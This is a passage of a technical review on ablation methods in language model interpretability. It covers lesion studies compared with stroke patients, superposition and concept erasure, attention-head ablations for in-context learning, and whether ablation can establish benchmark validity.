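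Roll and colleagues compared damage to MLP layers with damage to attention layers in the same model, at the same depth and with the same share of weights removed. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed more consistently. MLP damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. This contrast remained when they matched outputs for total number of symptoms. That is better evidence of specialisation than a drop on a single test, because lost capacity alone wouldn't predict different symptoms at the same level of damage. The differences are small, though, and the largest was 2.2 percentage points, for unclear meaning.

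The damaged models didn't closely resemble patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, most of them from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2% of the human samples. In a smaller set that human experts scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The effects also depended on model size. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between MLP and attention layers returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once.

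They interpret a lesion's effects as "a controlled stress test of model behavior", not as evidence of the damaged component's normal function. This interpretation suits the evidence well, because a stress test can show that damaging two parts has different effects without showing what either part does in the intact model.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) make stronger claims in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They write that lesions "reveal which computations are truly necessary" and call human language processing "the only available ground truth" for judging language models. They propose using data from stroke patients to find out which parts of a model matter for language.

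The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's brain damage from the kinds of errors the patient made, using 214 patients for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test. They then added random noise to the weights of single layers in a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, and gave it the same tests. From its errors, the statistical model predicted a brain lesion. The researchers compared this predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the damaged model's, and with the lesions of randomly chosen patients.

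The patients with similar errors were the better match in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions. Both figures are well above the 50% expected by chance, but the mean gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The counts exclude conditions in which the language model made almost no errors, gave almost no responses or made nearly all its errors of one type.

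A more serious problem is that the comparison uses only the proportions of different errors, not the identity of the damaged layer. If errors predict lesions in patients, any humanlike set of proportions, even one from a random number generator, should lead to a predicted lesion that resembles the lesions of patients with similar errors. The result therefore shows that the statistical model works on patients and that damaged language models can make errors in humanlike proportions, but not that any layer performs the function of a brain region. Comparing the results with those from made-up error patterns in the same range would have tested for this problem. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that a match doesn't imply the same mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with using patients' lesions as ground truth for a model's components.

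Their observations about individual layers are more relevant to specificity. Semantic errors were most common when they disturbed layers 8 to 20 of 40, and the first five layers were relatively robust. Roll and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern, in which early layers mattered most and damage beyond about 70% of the depth had little effect. The studies used different models, tests and kinds of damage, and adding noise to weights can have quite different effects from removing them. Neither pattern is a reliable guide to what a layer is for until someone applies both kinds of damage to the same model.

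## What can be removed when an ability is spread over many components?

Layers, heads and neurons are convenient to ablate because the architecture defines them as separate components, but an ability can be spread over many of them. A network can represent a feature (any property of the input that the network represents) as a pattern of activity over many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

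In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the example of minor public figures. A large language model has probably learned about more of them than it has neurons. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, so superposition works best when most features are absent from most inputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a toy network that stored more features in superposition as the features became rarer.

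### Two neurons, three features

Suppose two neurons hold three features along the directions

f₁ = (0.8, 0.6), f₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), f₃ = (0.28, −0.96).

When a feature is present, the neurons take the values in its direction. A later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of the neurons' activity with f₁ and setting negative results to zero, and it reads the other two the same way. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.28 and −0.35, so the later layer correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If features 2 and 3 occur together, they nearly cancel and the later layer reads only 0.2 for each, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together.

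The table gives each feature's reading when it is the only one present.

| Intervention | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set neuron 1 to zero | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| set neuron 2 to zero | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| project out f₁ | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| subtract only feature 1's contribution | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either neuron damages all three features and fully removes none. With neuron 1 at zero, features 1 and 2 also become indistinguishable to later layers, because both produce the activity (0, 0.6). A drop in a test score after such an ablation could come from damage to any of the three features, and damage to a feature that survives at 0.92 may not lower the score at all.

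### Projecting out a direction

If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the activity, projecting out v gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Any later component that reads along v now gets zero. In the toy example this removes feature 1 completely, but it also removes a little of the other two features, because their directions aren't perpendicular to f₁. The formula is zero ablation for a single direction, and as with other zero ablations, zero may be an unusual value there. Adding back the average of v·h, multiplied by v, turns it into mean ablation.

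A projection leaves behind any copy of the information along other directions, at other tokens or in other layers. Some properties also need more than one direction, such as a word's part of speech, which can take a dozen values.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure keeps removing directions until a simple classifier can no longer find the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, then projected out the directions it used. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

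A probe could detect whether a word began a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. So information can be present without the rest of the model using it, although earlier layers may have already used it. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The damage also varied with part of speech. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT sometimes replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

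But the method can remove far more than the property. To erase dependency labels, which describe how one word relates grammatically to another, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared it with two methods that remove less. Mean projection removes the direction between each class's average and the average of all the other classes. LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about the property while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before erasure.

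| Property erased | Original method | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The original method and LEACE both reduced the probe's accuracy on dependency labels to about the level of guessing, but word-prediction accuracy fell by 85 points with the original method and by 7 with LEACE. Most of the original drop must therefore have come from losing other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back, word-prediction accuracy recovered to 96.6% after LEACE and to 87.1% after the original method.

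For the first two properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the original method can't link the property to BERT's behaviour. They are right, but the control was hardly fair. For dependency labels, it removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which is enough to delete everything in it. Removing the same number of random parts is a useful control only when that number is small.

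Even a precise erasure removes only what a linear classifier can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers could still predict it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had presumably rebuilt it from information stored in a nonlinear form or in the representations of other words. A small drop in word prediction after an early erasure is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the property.

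### Ablating features found by an autoencoder

Projection and erasure both need someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions from the activity itself and describes each activation as

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error,

where d₁ is the direction of feature 1 and a₁ is how strongly the feature is active. Ablating feature 1 means subtracting a₁d₁. Unlike a projection, this changes nothing on inputs where a₁ is zero, so features 2 and 3 keep their full readings in the last row of the toy table.

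This assumes that the autoencoder found the three true directions. Real autoencoders often split a concept into several narrower features, so removing one leaves the others. The error term can also carry part of the ability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer of GPT-4. The resulting model predicted text no better than GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute. Keeping the error term during an ablation may therefore leave much of the ability in place, but dropping it damages the model before any feature is removed.

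### Parts defined by ablation

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activity, into parts, and it uses ablation to define them. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), counts a component as inactive on an input only if ablating it, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Both this paper and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aim for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with few needed on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests the components with random partial ablations. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations.

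Each part in this newest version belongs to one weight matrix and has the simplest possible form, a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token, and the adversary may multiply the part by any number from g to 1. The adversary can delete a part with g = 0 and reduce one with g = 0.3 to as little as 30% of its strength, but it cannot change one with g = 1.

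In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found 9,972 parts in use, about 205 of which were important at a typical token. Parts in attention layers usually spanned several heads, so ablating one head would remove pieces of many parts. Random ablations of the supposedly unimportant parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The adversary did much more damage, with a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness to an adversary might not even be desirable. Still, "unimportant" here means only that a part can be safely removed in typical combinations.

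The definition also handles spare parts awkwardly. If either of two parts is enough (an OR arrangement), marking only one as important satisfies the rule, and the preference for few important parts encourages this. Deleting that part from the real network would change nothing, because the other part is still there.

### Neurons that are enough but not needed

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, give an example of information that is easy to find and hard to remove. They ran BERT on texts by people and by six text generators, and recorded 768 numbers from each of its 12 layers at a special token that represents the whole text. They call these 9,216 numbers neurons. A probe using all of them distinguished human from machine text with 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on the generator.

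Blicharz and Grunwald trained a second probe with a penalty on the number of neurons it used, so that it relied on a small set. For each generator, between 45 and 62 neurons appeared in at least 80% of repeated selections. A new probe that read only these neurons reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy. They then replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages and tested the original probe again. Its accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere.

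Both results can be true because the first experiment tests whether the selected neurons hold enough information, while the second tests whether the other 9,000 lack it. Suppose the original probe gives machine text a score of +10 and human text −10, and the selected neurons supply 2 of the 10 points. Averaging them out leaves +8 and −8, so every answer stays right. A new probe trained on the selected neurons alone gets +2 and −2, which is still a clear difference if there is little noise.

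The selection method makes this outcome likely, because a penalty on the number of neurons tends to make a probe select only one neuron from a group that carries the same information. The ablation then leaves the rest of the group intact. Repeating the selection after each removal, as amnesic probing does, would better show how much has to be removed.

Blicharz and Grunwald also ran what they describe as a test of sufficiency, replacing the selected neurons' values in human texts with values from machine texts. The swap changed the original probe's answer for 1.1% to 8.2% of the texts, 10 to 16 times as many as swapping random neurons did. This shows that the selected neurons matter more than random ones, but a swap that fails on more than 90% of texts is weak evidence of sufficiency. The probe trained on those neurons alone is much better evidence. In the invented example, the swap moves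 a typical human text only from −10 to −6, but it would move a borderline text from −3 to +1 and flip the probe's answer. Cohere, whose texts were the hardest for the probe to classify, had the most flips.

Blicharz and Grunwald write that the remaining neurons "compensate", but they edited stored activity and didn't run BERT again, so nothing in the experiment could react to the damage. The result therefore shows redundancy without self-repair. In a running network, redundancy and self-repair could both hide the loss.

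### Can a direction work through an unused pathway?

The opposite problem arises when changing a direction has a large effect although the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction. If h is the activity on one prompt and k the activity on another, the swap gives

h′ = h + (v·k − v·h)v.

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search, which trains v so that replacing the activation's component along v with its value from another prompt makes the model answer as it would for that other prompt.

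Makelov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only unit 3 carries the signal from input to output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between units 1 and 2. Swapping the value along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though unit 3 hasn't changed, because the variation in unit 1 has activated unit 2.

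They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, and swapped its value between prompts with the names in opposite orders. A successful swap should remove the right name's lead. If it removes more than 100% of that lead, the wrong name leads on average.

| What they swapped | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
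|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer had a large effect even though the whole layer had almost none, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

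Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the check fails even on unit 3, which the toy network does use. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output weights ignore. Without that part, the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect. They also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that substantiated cases would reveal "latent causal structure" worth knowing about.

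The first objection is sound, because losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. But it doesn't answer the other evidence, especially the failed swap of the whole layer and the result with random weights. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP layers carry hardly any information about name position. Both sides therefore agree that GPT-2 doesn't rely on this layer for name position, and disagree mainly about what to call a direction in it that can still change the answer. Wu and colleagues' search also shows how widely the information is spread. In attention layer 8, they found no direction in any single head that flipped any answers, and the best two heads together gave a flip rate below 20%, compared with about 70% for the residual stream.

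Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. If an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping everything. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the MLP layer, where the part's effect is 46.7% and the whole's is −8%, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. In one small Qwen model, swapping along a learned direction in the last state moved the output about three times as far as swapping the whole state. Across many models, training the direction to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess.

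### Removing a direction without removing the ability

These experiments swapped activity instead of deleting it, but the toy network shows that deletion has the same problem. Projecting v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 out of the hidden units (5, 0, 5) gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The output is 0 for every other input too, so the network seems to have lost its ability to copy. Yet setting units 1 and 2 to zero, which removes every direction within them, leaves the output at 5. The projection gives the dormant unit 2 a negative value, which cancels the signal still present in unit 3.

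Makelov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 XL. They used a projection of this kind, with v allowed any length, to imitate a method that changes single facts by editing an MLP layer's weights. The imitation worked well in the middle layers. When they dropped the part of v that the layer's output weights ignore, the model's confidence in the new fact hardly rose. They conclude that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

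If projecting out a direction makes the score collapse, changing that direction can disrupt the ability, but the direction did not necessarily carry it. Ablating the whole component is a useful comparison. If that has little effect on the score, either the direction works through a normally unused pathway or the component contains signals that normally cancel each other.

The way a researcher chooses the direction also matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying assumptions, swapping activity along the difference between two classes' averages has about the same effect as swapping the whole state, while swapping along a direction trained to produce an effect can have a larger one. They tested only swaps and say that their numbers don't carry over to ablation. Their result is still a reason to prefer erasure methods that choose directions from labelled activity, such as mean projection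 and LEACE, over methods that train directions to break a behaviour.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to remove an ability, not just suppress it. After the projection in the toy network, unit 3 still holds the input. Changing a single weight, the one from unit 2 to the output, from 2 to 0 would fully restore the ability.

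## Which attention heads does learning from examples in the prompt depend on?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to improve its predictions or answers without changing its weights. Ablation studies have reached different conclusions over time about which attention heads this ability depends on. In 2022, the evidence suggested induction heads. A 2024 study removed a few of them from larger models and concluded that they were essential. A 2025 study found that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads.

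### Two ways to measure it

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two measures. One is accuracy on few-shot tasks. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", and the researcher counts how often the model answers correctly. The other uses ordinary text and compares the model's loss early and late in it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it falls as the model has more text to go on:

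loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500.

(Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round. In this order, a higher number means more in-context learning.)

They used the loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot accuracy on average. But after an early point in training, the loss difference was about 0.4 for nearly every model they measured, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy improves with model size, so a measure that hardly changes with size can't be a good stand-in for it.

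### Induction heads in small models

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, the head raises the logit of "Curie". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Curie" also contains information about "Marie". Researchers identify induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict the next token.

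Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in models with one to six layers, both with and without MLP layers. They zeroed one head at a time and held all attention patterns at their values from the intact run, so later heads could not respond by attending elsewhere. In the models without MLP layers, almost all of the loss difference came from induction heads. This is strong evidence because the heads' contributions in such a model are nearly additive when attention patterns are fixed.

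The ablation evidence from models with MLP layers is only suggestive, because redundant heads, rescaling by the final normalisation and disruption to the MLP layers could distort the result.

Ablating most of the other heads increased the loss difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that a damaged model predicts fewer tokens by ordinary means, which leaves more tokens that context can help it predict. The loss difference can therefore rise when a model gets worse.

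*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports no ablations on its larger models. For those models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads appear early in training, just as the loss difference jumps. The paper also examines an induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories, so it might help with few-shot tasks, but attention alone doesn't show that the model depends on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites the ablations only as causal evidence about the attention-only model.

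### Removing a few heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by the strength of their induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their average outputs over passages of ordinary English. In Llama, 1% is about 10 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

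Their main tasks had arbitrary labels, so without examples the models did no better than guessing. In one task, "Q A Q A" is labelled "Foo" because the letters repeat, and "F I O E" is labelled "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracy in per cent. Prompts contained ten examples for tasks with two labels and twenty for tasks with four.

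| Model | Task | Intact | Top 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | Top 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama | word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama | word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2 | repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
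| InternLM2 | word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2 | word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing induction heads did more damage than the control in every row, though the size of the gap varied a lot.

Crosbie and Shutova measured a model's gain from examples on ordinary language tasks as its accuracy with ten examples minus its accuracy with none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing induction heads that made up 1% of all heads cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing the same number of random heads cut it by 11.8%. Removing induction heads usually lowered accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them, which is evidence against general damage as the cause of the smaller gain. Exceptions included hate-speech detection in Llama.

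Crosbie and Shutova also tested blocking the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens, without removing the heads. In Llama, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, compared with 59.7% after removal. In InternLM2, blocking it in the top 3% reduced accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% after removal. They conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. But a blocked head has to spread its attention over other tokens and may then output misleading information, so part of the extra damage in InternLM2 could be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

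Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads "a fundamental mechanism underlying ICL" (in-context learning). They acknowledge that removing one set of heads can't rule out contributions from other mechanisms.

### Separating two kinds of head

Other researchers, including Todd and colleagues, had meanwhile found a different mechanism. Some heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to a model's activity can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

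To find these function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then set one head to its average output on correct prompts for the same task and calculate

function-vector score = P(right answer with the head set) − P(right answer without this change).

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of induction heads will therefore tend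 to remove many of the strongest function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and removed random heads for comparison. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. They had chosen the function-vector heads using 26 other tasks.

Removing the highest-ranked function-vector heads hurt accuracy most, and removing the highest-ranked induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads. A second experiment spared any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still did substantial harm. Replacing a removed head's output with zeros, or with the output of another randomly chosen head,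 didn't change the main findings.

The ranking was reversed for the loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

Yin and Steinhardt picked function-vector heads for their effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, but picked induction heads for where they attend in random text. This gave function-vector heads an advantage when the test was few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for choosing and testing heads reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The result is therefore better evidence about which heads few-shot accuracy depends on than about what those heads compute.

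### Why the conclusion changed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the disagreement with earlier work: the measure, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size. They consider the measure the most important.

A replication by Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, helps explain why the measure matters so much. They used the same kind of mean ablation on three models built around a 3-billion-parameter design. Again, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads hurt the loss difference more. They also plotted the damage at each position in a text after removing 9% of heads. The damage from losing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing.

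Invented numbers show what this does to the loss difference:

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Both ablations raise the model's loss at token 500 by the same amount. But removing function-vector heads raises the loss just as much at token 50, so the difference between the losses at the two tokens doesn't reflect that damage.

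Yin and Steinhardt also found that both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and that the gap widened in larger models. Extrapolating from small models, as Olsson and colleagues had cautiously done, would not have revealed this trend.

The remaining explanation for the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova is overlap between the heads they removed and the top function-vector heads. Measure and model size don't explain it, because Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy and used models larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, only one or two of the roughly ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed at the 1% level would have been top function-vector heads. Those heads could still account for much of the damage, but Yin and Steinhardt didn't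 test this model or the letter tasks.

The difference in tasks may be another reason. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that divides few-shot learning into recognising the possible answers and learning which input goes with which answer. Crosbie and Shutova's scoring compared only the permitted labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", so a model could do well without recognising that these were the possible answers. It had to learn an arbitrary rule, and the right label was usually in the prompt to copy. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals or antonyms, require the model to recognise a relation it already knows and produce a word that may not be in the prompt. Induction heads could matter more for the first sort of task and function-vector heads for the second. Testing this would require removing both kinds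 of head, with the same sparing procedure, on both sorts of task.

An experiment in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits this explanation. Models had to learn to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads can therefore be necessary when a model has to learn an unfamiliar pattern, even if they matter little for naming capitals.

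The effect of removing induction heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same text in the same order: an ordinary model, a grown model that started with four layers and added more by duplicating them during training, and a looped model that applies a block of eight layers twice. Removing enough induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

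### Could other heads be covering for the loss?

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, they deliberately left the strongest function-vector heads in place, and those heads may have compensated for the loss. One way to check is conditional co-ablation with the function-vector heads as the main set.

The closest test so far measured copying rather than performance on few-shot tasks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads removed 60.8% of this improvement. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while ablating matched sets of random heads typically removed 1.9%. The group was selected using the model's weights, without reference to the copying test.

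The paper describes the other 25 heads as nearly inert individually and concludes that they carry redundant machinery for copying. Several of them could instead supply the same information, which the induction heads need. The experiment also didn't compare these heads' contributions before and after the five induction heads were removed, so it can't distinguish self-repair from copying that was already happening.

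### What the trained model can't show

There is good evidence that, in trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy on many familiar tasks depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. There is also good evidence that induction heads matter for copying and for learning some arbitrary patterns. It is not yet known whether function-vector heads can replace induction heads, or whether the same division of work holds in much larger models.

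Induction heads might also have been necessary earlier, during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. These heads might instead still do induction alongside other work, which would lower their induction scores, but Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely because removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction still does substantial harm.

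Ablating the finished model can't show what it needed during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop. But if only the usual induction heads were suppressed, the model could learn induction in other heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of which training examples give rise to particular heads, some heads in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model became much weaker at induction while others became stronger.

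## Can ablation show that a benchmark measures a real capability?

Ablation can show that a score depends on some part of a network, but this doesn't establish that the score reflects the ability in the benchmark's title. Few-shot accuracy and the loss difference are both called in-context learning, yet different heads mattered depending on which one researchers measured. Psychologists call the ability or trait that a test is supposed to measure a construct, and they call the question of whether the test measures it validity.

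### The causal account of validity

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall. For a reasoning benchmark to meet them, models must have a reasoning ability, and differences in that ability must cause differences in their scores.

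Borsboom and colleagues contrast their definition with theories that base validity on correlations and on what the construct's name means. Correlation is a weak basis for validity. For example, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, rejects the argument that ablation can supply causal evidence that a benchmark measures a real capability. The argument is that psychologists can't set a person's reasoning ability to a chosen level and see what happens to the score, but researchers can do something close to this in a network. A realist (someone who thinks that models have capabilities in Borsboom's sense) could then say that if particular circuits produce the behaviour we call reasoning,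 reasoning is a causal structure inside the model. Ablation would have to establish several things to support this claim.

1. The part really affects the score. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, requires code that removes only the intended head, a measure that isn't already at its floor or ceiling, and matched controls on data that the researchers didn't use to choose the head. The first requirement is easy to miss, because one natural way to write the code zeroes values after the layer has already mixed its heads together.
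2. The part matters on several tests of the ability that differ in format and content, and much less on tests of other abilities (specificity).
3. Weakening the part lowers the score by degrees, and restoring it raises the score again. The definition concerns variation, and deleting a part only compares all with nothing.
4. The part does some of the work that the ability consists of, and doesn't merely read the question or print the answer.
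5. Differences in this mechanism explain why some models score higher than others.

Even the second condition is hard to meet. Five heads in GPT-2 small passed the controls on a simple copying task, but their specificity to that task wasn't robust.

Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two inferences can each be well supported without supporting the conclusion drawn from chaining them. Suppose one study shows that a group of attention heads causes much of a model's score on a law exam, and another shows that models with higher scores give better legal advice. It doesn't follow that those heads help with legal advice, because they might only select the answer letter.

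### Freiesleben's objection

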